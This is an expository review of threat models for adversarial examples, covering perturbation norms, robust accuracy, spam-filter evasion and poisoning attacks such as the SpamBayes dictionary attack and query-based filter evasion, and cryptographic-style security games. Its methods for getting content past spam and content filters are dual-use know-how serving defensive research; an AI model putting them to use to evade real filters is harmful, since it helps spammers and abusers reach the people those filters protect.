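# Security definitions and threat models for adversarial examples

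## Classifiers, attackers and what a threat model states

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. The attacker might be a spammer who rewords a message until a filter lets it through, or a researcher who alters a photograph until a program mislabels it. More than 3,000 papers on the subject already existed when Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set out to standardise its measurements in *RobustBench*. Most defences are evaluated against the same hypothetical attacker, who can change each pixel of an image by up to a small fixed amount. Researchers disagree about how strongly a good score against this attacker indicates security, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a few definitions.

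A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a grey-scale photograph, the input is a list of numbers x, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour photograph needs three numbers per pixel. A neural network turns x into one probability for each possible label and returns the label with the highest probability, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) denotes C(x). Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit a large collection of labelled images. Developers then test the network on labelled images held back from training. The test error is the share of these images that it mislabels, and the accuracy is the share that it labels correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10,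 a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes.

Test error is an average over images that nobody chose with bad intent, so it is a poor guide to how a classifier performs when somebody picks the image to fool it. The best-known demonstration is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture "gibbon", according to the caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints the example.

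Many papers define an adversarial example narrowly, as an input made by slightly changing one that the model had handled correctly. The panda picture fits this definition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broader definition that covers any input an attacker made in order to cause a mistake. Under this definition, a spammer who writes a message from scratch has also produced an adversarial example, although there is no original to compare it with. The broad definition is the better starting point for discussing security because it leaves open what the attacker has to work with.

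### Measuring the size of a change

The narrow sense needs a measure of "small". Suppose an image has four pixels with the values (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), and one attacker changes two pixels while another changes all four.

| Altered image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.23, 0.50, 0.66, 0.90) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.23, 0.53, 0.67, 0.87) | 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The three columns are Lp norms, the usual measures of the size of a change. L0 is the number of pixels that differ. L2 is the straight-line distance. For the first image, it is the square root of 0.03² + 0.04², which is 0.05. L∞ (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values changed.

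A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make in the chosen norm. With L∞ and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the second attacker is within the budget and the first exceeds it. With L2 and a budget of 0.055, the result is reversed. A budget is therefore meaningless without its norm, and the choice of norm favours some attackers over others.

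The four-pixel image is also too small to show why an L∞ budget gives an attacker so much power. Goodfellow and his co-authors explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose those absolute values average 0.1 and ε is 8/255. The total then rises by about 0.013 for the four-pixel image and by about 9.6 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, even though each value changes by the same amount in both. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that they behave linearly enough for the effect to carry over.

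### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy asks whether the classifier labels each test image correctly. Robust accuracy asks whether it would still do so after the worst change that the budget permits:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{1}\big[\,C(x_i+\delta)=y_i\,\big]$$

Here N is the number of test images, xᵢ is one of them and yᵢ is its true label. The change δ is a list of numbers that the attacker adds to the image pixel by pixel (the results must stay between 0 and 1), and ‖δ‖ₚ is its size in the chosen norm. The term in brackets is 1 if the altered image still gets the true label and 0 if it does not. The "min" takes the worst result over all permitted changes, so one damaging δ is enough to turn an image's 1 into a 0. The sum and the division by N average these results over the test images. Robust accuracy can never exceed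 ordinary accuracy, because making no change is always permitted.

The formula assumes that yᵢ is still the right answer after the change. This holds only if the budget is small enough that no permitted change alters what the picture shows.

Equivalently, one can find the smallest change that causes an error on each image and report the share of images for which it exceeds ε, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) do in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Suppose the smallest changes for five images are 0 (the classifier is already wrong), 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. Ordinary accuracy is 80%, while robust accuracy is 40% at ε = 8/255 and 20% at ε = 0.06. Robust accuracy is therefore a curve that depends on ε, and a published figure is one point on it. The curves of two models can cross, so their ranking can change with ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L∞ budget for ten models on ImageNet, a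 collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, every model moved by at least two places in the ranking.

### Goal, knowledge and permitted actions

The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, which describes the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, if the attacker may change the image in any way, anybody can fool a classifier by painting over the whole picture.

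The attacker's goal may be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker needs one particular wrong label. Often only one kind of mistake matters to the attacker. Someone who distributes malware wants a detector to label it harmless and gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless program.

A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the predicted label. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameter values. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a query budget, which is the maximum number of inputs the attacker may submit, and limits on computation and time.

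Researchers usually test the white-box case. Carlini and colleagues defend this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key that its owner can easily replace. There is also a practical reason, which is that an attacker with only query access can train a substitute model on the original's outputs, and inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original too. Carlini and Wagner therefore call the white-box assumption both conservative and realistic.

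Most of the difficulty with threat models concerns which actions the attacker is permitted. In the norm-bounded threat model, the standard one for images, the attacker starts from an image drawn from the test data and may change it by at most ε. Gilmer and colleagues ask where this starting image comes from, and whether a real attacker would have to accept it or could choose another. Altered malware must still do its damage, but it can look as different from the original program as the attacker likes.

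These three headings remain in use. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), a defence for a model that matches images with text, specifies an attacker who wants any wrong label, knows the network's weights and the list of class names, and may make changes up to a bound in an Lp norm. A defence's claims apply only within the threat model it specifies. If its designers claim that it withstands L2 changes of up to 1.5, an error caused by a larger change may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not count as a break under Carlini and colleagues' rule. For the same reason, attack success rates from different threat models do not belong in one ranking. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, makes this point about attacks on those systems.

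### How an attack searches, and what its failure leaves open

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. An attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes, 2018). The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes, so it shows which direction to move each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the gibbon, takes a single step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any pixel outside the budget back within it. Researchers often run PGD from several random starting positions within the permitted range. These attacks depend on the direction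 of the change, since random noise of the same size seldom causes an error.

The same search can serve as a defence. In adversarial training, developers attack their own training images and fit the network to the altered versions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated this as choosing the parameters that minimise the average worst-case loss. They used PGD to approximate the worst case and reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a white-box PGD attack. The top entry on RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard, now stands at 73.71%. This kind of robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel averaged the results of 98 models trained to resist L∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found 53.44% robust accuracy and 87.49% ordinary accuracy. The ordinary accuracy was about 12 points below that of the best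 undefended classifier.

All these robust accuracies are measured by using attacks to search for errors. Any error an attack finds is real, but the attack can miss others, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Suppose that for the third of the five images above, the smallest change an attack finds that causes an error is 0.04, although a change of 0.02 would be enough. The measured robust accuracy at 8/255 is then 60%, while the true value is still 40%.

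Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks that succeeded on 100% of images. Similar reversals have happened many times, so evaluators now ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

AutoAttack is the standard first test. It runs four attacks in sequence, three that use gradients and one that only queries the model, and each attack tries only the images that the earlier ones did not fool the model with. It needs no manual tuning and is considerably stronger than a single PGD run. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a training method whose models score 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, at the same budget. AutoAttack also misses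 some errors. The second entry on RobustBench scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but an attack adapted to the defence lowered its score to 73.10%.

A certificate avoids the problem by proving that no permitted change can alter the label of a given image. The share of images that are both correctly labelled and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. Certificates tend to be conservative. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a method may fail to certify an image that is safe. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of any useful size. A certificate also covers only the changes that the threat model permits.

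Suppose someone runs a filter that keeps banned pictures off a website and reads that a classifier has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. This means that for about 74 in 100 test images, the known attacks found no error within 8/255 of the original. But people who want to get a banned picture through can crop it, add a border or pick a different picture, and they can keep trying. What can someone who must protect a system against them learn from a high robust accuracy?

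The researchers who developed the field's methods have given different answers. Mądry and colleagues called robustness against well-defined classes of attack a stepping stone towards fully resistant models. They compared their attacker, which is limited to gradient information, to the computationally limited adversary of cryptography, a field that defines security through games with exact winning conditions. Carlini and colleagues cautioned that robustness in an Lp norm does not imply robustness against realistic attackers, but said that a model lacking the first almost certainly lacks the second. Gilmer and colleagues argued that most papers on defences had dealt with "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern.

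## Threat models before deep learning and the later turn to small perturbations

Spam filters and intrusion detectors had human opponents years before anyone fooled a neural network with an altered image of a panda. In the 2000s, researchers working on these systems built threat models around what such opponents wanted and how much effort or money each action took. The norm-bounded threat model came from a different research question and omits much of this.

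### Sorting attacks along three axes

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, with a network intrusion detector as the example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended the taxonomy and applied it to spam. The taxonomy classifies attacks along three axes: influence, security violation and specificity.

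Influence describes whether an attack changes the training data. A causative attack does, while an exploratory attack exploits mistakes that the trained classifier already makes. Later authors mostly call these poisoning and evasion. Every attack in the previous section was an evasion attack.

The security violation is the kind of harm an attack causes. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the classifier. An availability attack makes the system useless to legitimate users, usually by making it block harmless inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang et al., 2011) added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information about the training data or the system's users.

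Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which succeed with any input from a broad class. In the previous section, "targeted" instead meant that the attacker needed one particular wrong label. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field's first decade, uses "attack specificity" for the sense about inputs and "error specificity" for the sense about labels.

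A spammer who swaps suspicious words for less common synonyms carries out an exploratory integrity attack. The attack is targeted if the spammer needs to get one particular message past the filter, and indiscriminate if a message from any of several campaigns would do. Barreno and colleagues noted that such rewording may have a practical limit, because garbled messages generate fewer sales.

To study poisoning, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate email. In their dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. The filter's owner correctly marks them as spam and retrains the filter, which then treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate email. The owner may respond by switching the filter off, which lets spam through. In experiments with an initial training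 set of 10,000 messages, relatively few attack emails made from a spelling dictionary caused the filter to block about 10% of legitimate email, and they considered a filter with that error rate unusable. A list of 90,000 words from online discussion groups did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings.

They also tested a focused attack, in which the attacker guesses the words of one expected email, such as a customer's order to a rival firm, and sends spam containing those words.

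| Attack | Influence | Violation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword one chosen spam message until it passes | exploratory | integrity | targeted |
| Try many spam messages until one passes | exploratory | integrity | indiscriminate |
| Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | causative | availability | indiscriminate |
| Focused attack on one expected email | causative | availability | targeted |

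Robust accuracy measures resistance to a targeted attack in this sense, because the attacker has to succeed on the particular image they are given. An indiscriminate attacker, who needs only one success on any image, is much harder to stop. The top RobustBench entry has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so among five random test images there is a 78% chance (1 − 0.7371⁵) that known attacks can make at least one fool the classifier within the budget.

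Barreno and colleagues generally assumed that the attacker can produce any input, and they added restrictions only where a particular system imposed them. For example, an attacker may control every data packet at its source, but routers along the way can alter the packets or change their order of arrival. The norm-bounded threat model instead starts with a restriction and applies it to every system.

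### The cheapest message that gets through

An attacker who can send any input still prefers some inputs to others. Dalvi et al. (2004) modeled spam filtering as a game and included the attacker's costs. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured the attacker's success by these costs.

Their spammer has an ideal message, xᵃ, which makes the best possible sales pitch. Any change makes it less effective, and some changes hurt more than others. The cost of sending message x instead is

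$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

Here xᵢ is one feature of the message, for example 1 if it contains a certain word and 0 otherwise, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost message that the filter lets through.

Suppose a filter adds up a weight for each word and blocks any message that scores above 3. The spammer's ideal message scores 5. Deleting the product's name would lower the score by 2.5 but ruin the pitch, which we count as 10 units of damage. Misspelling "free" lowers the score by 1.2 and misspelling "buy" lowers it by 1.0, with 1 unit of damage each. The least damaging message that gets through has both misspellings, with a score of 2.8 and 2 units of damage. A spammer who only wanted to alter as few words as possible would delete the name instead.

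The formula closely resembles a norm. If every aᵢ is 1 and the features are words marked present or absent, a(x) is the number of changed words, which is the L0 size of the change. With other costs, the messages within a given price form a stretched version of a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a central one. But the centre of this set is the message that the attacker most wants to send, whereas in the norm-bounded threat model it is an image from the test data. The costs come from the attacker's business, and there is no fixed limit ε. A spammer who cannot get through for a cost of 2 can pay 3 if the sale is still worth it. The defender therefore learns the price of getting through, which can be compared with what the attacker stands to gain.

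A norm can be a reasonable model of such an attacker if somebody gives a reason for it. Gilmer and colleagues exempted one earlier paper on spam detection from their criticism because it realistically justified its L0 limit on the attacker.

Lowd and Meek's attacker does not know the filter's weights, but has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can send test messages to see whether they pass. When all changes count equally, the search starts from the message that passes and compares it with the ideal message, the one the attacker most wants to send. It repeatedly undoes one of the differences between them, or replaces two differences with a single new one, as long as the filter still passes the result. Lowd and Meek proved that for linear filters this search ends at a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, after a number of queries that grows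 only polynomially with the size of the problem.

They tested the method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages hand-labelled by their recipients. With a list of 23,000 English words, the median disguised message differed from the ideal in 23 words for the first filter and 10 for the second, and no result had a cost above 1.5 times the minimum. The median number of queries was 261,000 for the first filter and 119,000 for the second. Using only the 1,000 most common words reduced these medians to 25,000 and 10,000 but required slightly more changes to the message. These figures exclude runs in which the search failed at its first step (16.3% for one filter and 27.6% for the other).

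The experiment modeled the attacker's aims less faithfully than the theory did. Lowd and Meek set every aᵢ to 1, so they too counted words, and they did not measure how much a misspelling reduces sales. Huang and colleagues raised further problems. Real attackers have to send emails, and it may be hard to write one with exactly the features that the search calls for. Even a polynomial number of queries may be too many. A spammer also needs only a message whose cost is low enough, not the lowest possible. This brings back something like a budget, although the attacker's profits determine its size.

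### What the attacker knows and can change

Huang and colleagues accepted Kerckhoffs' principle, the usual argument for white-box testing, and so advised against relying on secrets. But they also warned that an analysis may be overly pessimistic if its threat model gives the attacker an unrealistic amount of information, since an attacker who knows everything can reconstruct the classifier exactly and design the optimal attack.

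Huang and colleagues considered separately what an attacker knows about the learning algorithm, the features and the data. Designers should assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, and should be wary of relying on secret features, since many features are in common use. The data can more plausibly be kept secret, because many systems protect it separately. They then measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. An attacker who knows only the language of a SpamBayes user can send emails containing a whole dictionary. One who knows which words are common in the user's email can do at least as much damage with a shorter list, and one who knows roughly what a particular email will contain can make the filter block it.

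They treated the attacker's capabilities in the same way. A spammer can write any message but can insert only a limited number into the training data. An attacker who tampers with measurements of network traffic can affect every measurement, but only to a limited degree, because other people's traffic passes through the same links. This second limit resembles a perturbation budget, but it follows from how the network operates. It also gave little protection. An attacker who could observe only one entry point, and who added enough traffic to raise the average load on the links by 10%, increased a later denial-of-service attack's chance of escaping detection from 3.67% to 28%.

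Biggio and co-workers combined these elements into a framework with four parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. As Biggio and Roli set it out, the goal covers the security violation and both kinds of specificity. Knowledge, written θ, lists what the attacker knows of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, with estimates in place of whatever is missing. Capability covers influence over training and the set Φ(x) of inputs into which the attacker can turn x. The strategy then follows from the rest. For an evasion attack on a single input, it is

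$$x^\star\in\arg\max_{x'\in\Phi(x)}\;\mathcal{A}(x',\theta)$$

where 𝒜 measures how well x′ serves the attacker's goal. This makes the threat model something that a computer can run: once the goal, the knowledge and Φ are fixed, finding the attack is an optimisation problem.

A norm ball is one possible Φ. For some malware detectors, a more suitable Φ lets the attacker add instructions that never execute but not remove existing ones, because that could break the program. Biggio and Roli also recommend plotting a classifier's performance as the attacker grows stronger, instead of reporting it at one strength. With a norm ball as Φ, this plot is the curve of robust accuracy against ε.

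### From studying networks to bounding attackers

By 2013 researchers knew that simple linear filters were easy to evade, but some hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. That year, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files had succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and his co-workers suspected that the attack had failed because it was suited to linear classifiers. They designed a gradient-based attack that evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks.

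Szegedy and colleagues (2013) arrived at a similar attack in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but for a different reason. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to interpret what deep networks learn. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the effect was not specific to one training run.

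For this purpose, it made sense to look for the smallest change. A tiny change that flips the label shows that the network does not recognise images the way people do, even if nobody would ever want to make that change. A spammer has no such interest in small changes. Biggio and Roli consider the main misconception about evasion attacks to be that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. In their view, a security test should let the attacker use the whole of Φ and aim for the most confident error, because an input that only just crosses the boundary is easier to defend against. Several defences that worked against minimal changes failed against high-confidence attacks. Biggio and Roli also claim that minimal changes give guarantees only against an average level of perturbation, which is too strong. This is true if one reports only the average size of the smallest changes, but knowing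 the smallest change for every image gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation size.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues gave the fixed budget its familiar form by limiting the change to each pixel and looking for the most damaging change within that limit, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had minimised the distance from the original image. They expected a classifier to withstand such changes for two reasons. An 8-bit image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not react to them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they allowed a much larger change, 0.25 of the full range, because the pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the altered digits. Both reasons concern what a good classifier should ignore, not what an attacker wants or can do.

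A fixed L∞ budget was also convenient because it suited the single-step fast gradient sign method. Szegedy and colleagues' method needed a slow optimisation for each image, which made training on many adversarial examples impractical. The single-step method let Goodfellow and colleagues do this, partly to improve accuracy on ordinary images. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered one network's ordinary test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network and some changes to the training procedure, the error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues described the procedure as a game against an adversary, but they used the adversary mainly for training.

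Other researchers soon treated small perturbations as a security threat. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues cited about 70 papers that regarded robustness to restricted perturbations as improving security. Many of these papers suggested that an attack was more dangerous if people could not see it, usually without specifying who would inspect the inputs.

### Did the two literatures grow apart?

Biggio and Roli argue that deep learning researchers worked independently of the older research and rediscovered much of it. Their examples include attacks that use a substitute model and iterative attacks with projected gradients, the family that includes PGD. Some of these ideas were their own, so they are not neutral.

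The dates support Biggio and Roli. Lowd and Meek presented their paper in August 2005, and the first version of Barreno's taxonomy appeared in March 2006. A workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments followed in 2007. Szegedy and colleagues first posted their paper on 21 December 2013. Priority is less clear for gradient attacks on neural networks, which Biggio and Roli themselves describe as a parallel discovery.

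Citations support the claim for the early years. The related-work section of Goodfellow and colleagues' paper discusses Szegedy and colleagues and two early attempts at a defence, but none of the work on spam, malware or intrusion detection. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, agreed that research on perturbation defences had mostly developed without close connections to the earlier field.

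The separation was never complete, though, and the two literatures shared vocabulary fairly soon. *SoK* (2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, uses the terms integrity and availability, but it defines an integrity attack as one that induces outputs of the adversary's choosing. Barreno and colleagues had used the term for attacks that let something harmful through. The wider definition suits an image classifier, where mistaking a panda for a gibbon lets nothing harmful through. Carlini and colleagues also ask that a threat model state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which match the first three parts of Biggio's framework.

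Barreno and colleagues' treatment of the attacker's costs had less influence. Gilmer and colleagues built on their taxonomy but, for simplicity, replaced its costs with a yes or no, while noting that more general costs could be interesting for particular systems. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues cite Barreno and colleagues when they propose adding the costs of attack and defence to the usual description of an attacker. They trace the deep-learning work back to Szegedy and colleagues and describe its Lp constraints as "tractable but incomplete".

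## Cryptographic security games, and robustness written as one

In the early days of modern cryptography, designers supported a new cipher with informal arguments, and people considered it secure until somebody broke it. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, recall this period and argue that language models now need formal definitions for the same reason. Defences against adversarial examples, such as defensive distillation, have a similar history. Cryptographers later defined security through games with exact rules and proved theorems about who can win them. Several groups have since written robustness as a game too, so the two kinds of definition can be compared part by part.

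### A game for encryption

A security game is a hypothetical procedure between a challenger, who runs the system honestly, and an adversary, who tries to break it. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, describes it as a probability experiment that measures how often the adversary would win over all the random choices.

The standard game for encryption is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. In the version in UNCG's *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a university course handout, it goes as follows:

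1. The challenger draws a secret key at random. A number called the security parameter, λ, determines the key's length.
2. The adversary sends any messages it likes to an encryption oracle, which returns their encryptions under the secret key. An oracle is a device that answers one kind of question without showing how it works.
3. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length. The challenger tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it and hands over the result, c.
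4. The adversary may query the oracle again, even with the two messages it has just chosen.
5. The adversary guesses which message c contains and wins if the guess is right.

The adversary can always win this game against electronic codebook (ECB) mode, a simple way of encrypting. ECB encrypts each block of a message separately, so under a given key the same block always produces the same output. The adversary chooses a block of zeros and a block of ones, receives c, and then asks the oracle to encrypt the zeros. If the answer equals c, the challenger picked the zeros. The same attack works against every deterministic cipher, so practical encryption adds fresh randomness. In Keeler and Smyth's worked example, a vote for candidate 2 becomes (10, 12) when the random number is 3, but would become (20, 9) if it were 5.

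An adversary that always guesses the first message wins half the time without any effort. Cryptographers therefore measure success by the advantage, which is the distance from this baseline:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(\lambda)=\left|\Pr[\text{adversary wins}]-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The adversary has an advantage of 1/2 against ECB, which is the maximum. Requiring an advantage of exactly zero would be too strict, because an adversary can always guess a key, test it with the oracle and toss a coin if the key is wrong. This gives it an advantage of 2^−(λ+1), or about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁹ for a 128-bit key.

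The definition therefore requires a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/λᶜ for every constant c as λ grows. For example, 2^−λ is negligible and 1/λ² is not. Moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys divides 2^−λ by 2¹²⁸ but divides 1/λ² by only four. The definition also limits the adversary's running time to a polynomial in λ, since an adversary with unlimited time could try every key. A scheme is secure if every polynomial-time adversary has a negligible advantage.

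"Every adversary" includes attacks that nobody has invented yet, so testing cannot establish security in this sense. Cryptographers instead use proof by reduction, in which they show how to turn any successful adversary into a solution to another problem they believe is hard. Keeler and Smyth use the example of an election scheme that encrypts each vote. Suppose an algorithm A can tell which of two votes a ballot contains. One can use A to build an algorithm B that plays a game against the encryption scheme itself. B lets A choose the two votes, submits them as its own two messages, and gives A the resulting ciphertext as a ballot. B simulates the rest of the election and copies A's guess. B wins exactly as often as A does, so if the encryption is secure in that game, no efficient A exists.

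*Formalization of security* (2026) gives the general form of a reduction, which bounds the adversary's winning probability in terms of the solver's, and the solver's running time in terms of the adversary's. The second bound matters because a problem can still be hard if its only solvers are extremely slow.

Such a proof holds only if the underlying problem is hard. According to UNCG, the only cipher with an unconditional proof is the one-time pad, which needs a key as long as the message. For ciphers that keep no state between messages, an unconditional proof would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are not easy to solve. That is notoriously difficult to prove.

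The game follows Kerckhoffs' principle, published in 1883, because the adversary can be any efficient algorithm, including one written with full knowledge of the cipher. Only the key and the coin toss are secret, and the challenger draws both anew for each game. If a key leaks, its owner can draw another. White-box tests of classifiers go further than the principle because they also reveal the parameters, which leaves an ordinary classifier with nothing that could serve as a key. The parameters would make a poor key anyway, because replacing them means retraining the network.

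### Evasion as a game: EV-CSA

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, published in 2020, turned the norm-bounded attack into a game called evasion under chosen-sample attacks (EV-CSA). Its inputs are a classifier C, a set of test images, a budget ε and a number of attempts N. The main procedure has four lines:

- Lines 1 and 2 set two counters to zero, q for attempts and n for successes, and open an empty record of attempts.
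- Line 3 runs the adversary, which receives ε, N, the test images and a description of the classifier. It can call two oracles, Classify and Attack.
- Line 4 returns the success rate, n/N.

The Classify oracle (lines 5 and 6) runs the classifier on any input and returns its label. The Attack oracle takes a starting image x, an altered image x′ and a target label:

- Line 7 ends the game if the adversary has used all N attempts.
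- Line 8 refuses the attempt if the adversary has already used x as a starting image.
- Lines 9 and 10 add one to q and record the pair.
- Line 11 checks whether the classifier gives x′ the target label and whether x′ is within ε of x.
- Line 12 adds one to n if both are true, and line 13 returns control to the adversary.

The description of the classifier in line 3 determines what the adversary knows. An adversary given the full code and parameters is white-box, and it gains nothing from Classify because it can run the classifier itself. If the description covers the network but omits the defence, the adversary is grey-box. The Attack oracle is used only for scoring, and a real attacker has no equivalent.

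Suppose N is 4 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The adversary changes the first image by 0.02 and gets the target label, which counts as a success. It also gets the target label on the second image, but the change of 0.05 exceeds ε, so this does not count. It tries to resubmit the second image with a smaller change, but line 8 does not allow it. The third image keeps its true label, and the attack on the fourth succeeds, so the game returns 2/4.

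Sharad and colleagues included line 8 because an adversary with one successful image could otherwise change a few pixels, submit it again and get credit for the same discovery many times. Cryptographic games also rule out trivial wins. In the chosen-ciphertext game, a harder version of IND-CPA, the adversary can also have any ciphertext decrypted except the challenge c. It may even submit c with one bit flipped. This is enough to win against counter mode, a common encryption method that passes IND-CPA under a standard assumption, because the decryption is the original message with one bit flipped, and the adversary can flip that bit back.

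Line 8 excludes much more than that, because it forbids every further attempt on the same image, including attempts that a real attacker could make. This doesn't hinder a white-box adversary against a deterministic classifier, because the adversary can test an altered image before submitting it. But Sharad and colleagues designed the game for classifiers that add random noise to their input, where the same altered image may fail once and succeed the next time. If an image fools such a classifier 10% of the time, an attacker who can send it twenty times has an 88% chance of at least one success. EV-CSA would give that image an expected success rate of 10%.

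The game also lacks a cryptographic notion of security. Sharad and colleagues call a defence effective against a given attack if the attack's success rate becomes much smaller, or if the attack needs a much larger ε to keep its old success rate. They do not define "much", and they compare one attack at a time. (In the untargeted version, line 11 compares the label of x′ with the classifier's own label for x, which may already be wrong.)

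In their experiments, the defence's success depended on the attack. Their defence adds noise to every pixel and then simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it. On ImageNet it correctly labelled 53.44% of images made with the fast gradient sign method and 70% of those made with one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks. The attacker in these tests knew the network but ignored the defence. Adaptive white-box attacks then defeated this defence and two other randomised ones, although more noise forced the attacks to run longer or make larger changes. By their definition, the defence is effective against the attacks that ignored it and ineffective against the adaptive ones, whereas a cryptographer would call it broken because one efficient adversary can defeat it.

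### Ordering what attackers know

*SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) replaced the loose terms white-box and black-box with a set of oracles. Each oracle supplies one kind of information about the model, the data, the training procedure or the defence. One oracle dominates another if an efficient algorithm can compute the second one's answers from the first one's. For example, the model's parameters dominate its output scores, because anyone with the parameters can compute the scores, and the scores dominate the labels. In some pairs, such as the training data and the parameters, neither dominates the other. Two attacks are easy to compare when one attacker's knowledge dominates the other's.

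The notation has room for adaptive attackers, but none of the attacks in the 83 recent papers surveyed were adaptive. None of them used information about a defence.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game also replaces the norm with a distinguisher, a procedure meant to flag adversarial inputs. The attacker generates candidates until one passes the attacker's own copy of the distinguisher, then submits it. The attacker loses if the defender's distinguisher flags it. The idea comes from cryptography, where a distinguisher can be any efficient algorithm. Fenaux and Kerschbaum instead want one that matches a human observer or whatever detection system is in place, and they treat Lp norms as approximations of it. When they apply the game to PGD, the distinguisher is again an L∞ limit of 8/255.

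### Making attacks infeasible with signatures

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, adopted more of the cryptographic definition, including the limit on computing time. In their game, the challenger draws training examples and trains a classifier h. It then draws a new example x with true label y and gives both to the adversary. The adversary can query h and draw further examples before submitting x′. The adversary wins if x′ differs from x in at most b positions (an L0 budget) and h gives x′ a label other than y. The classifier may abstain to flag possible tampering, and the adversary does not win if h abstains on an altered input.

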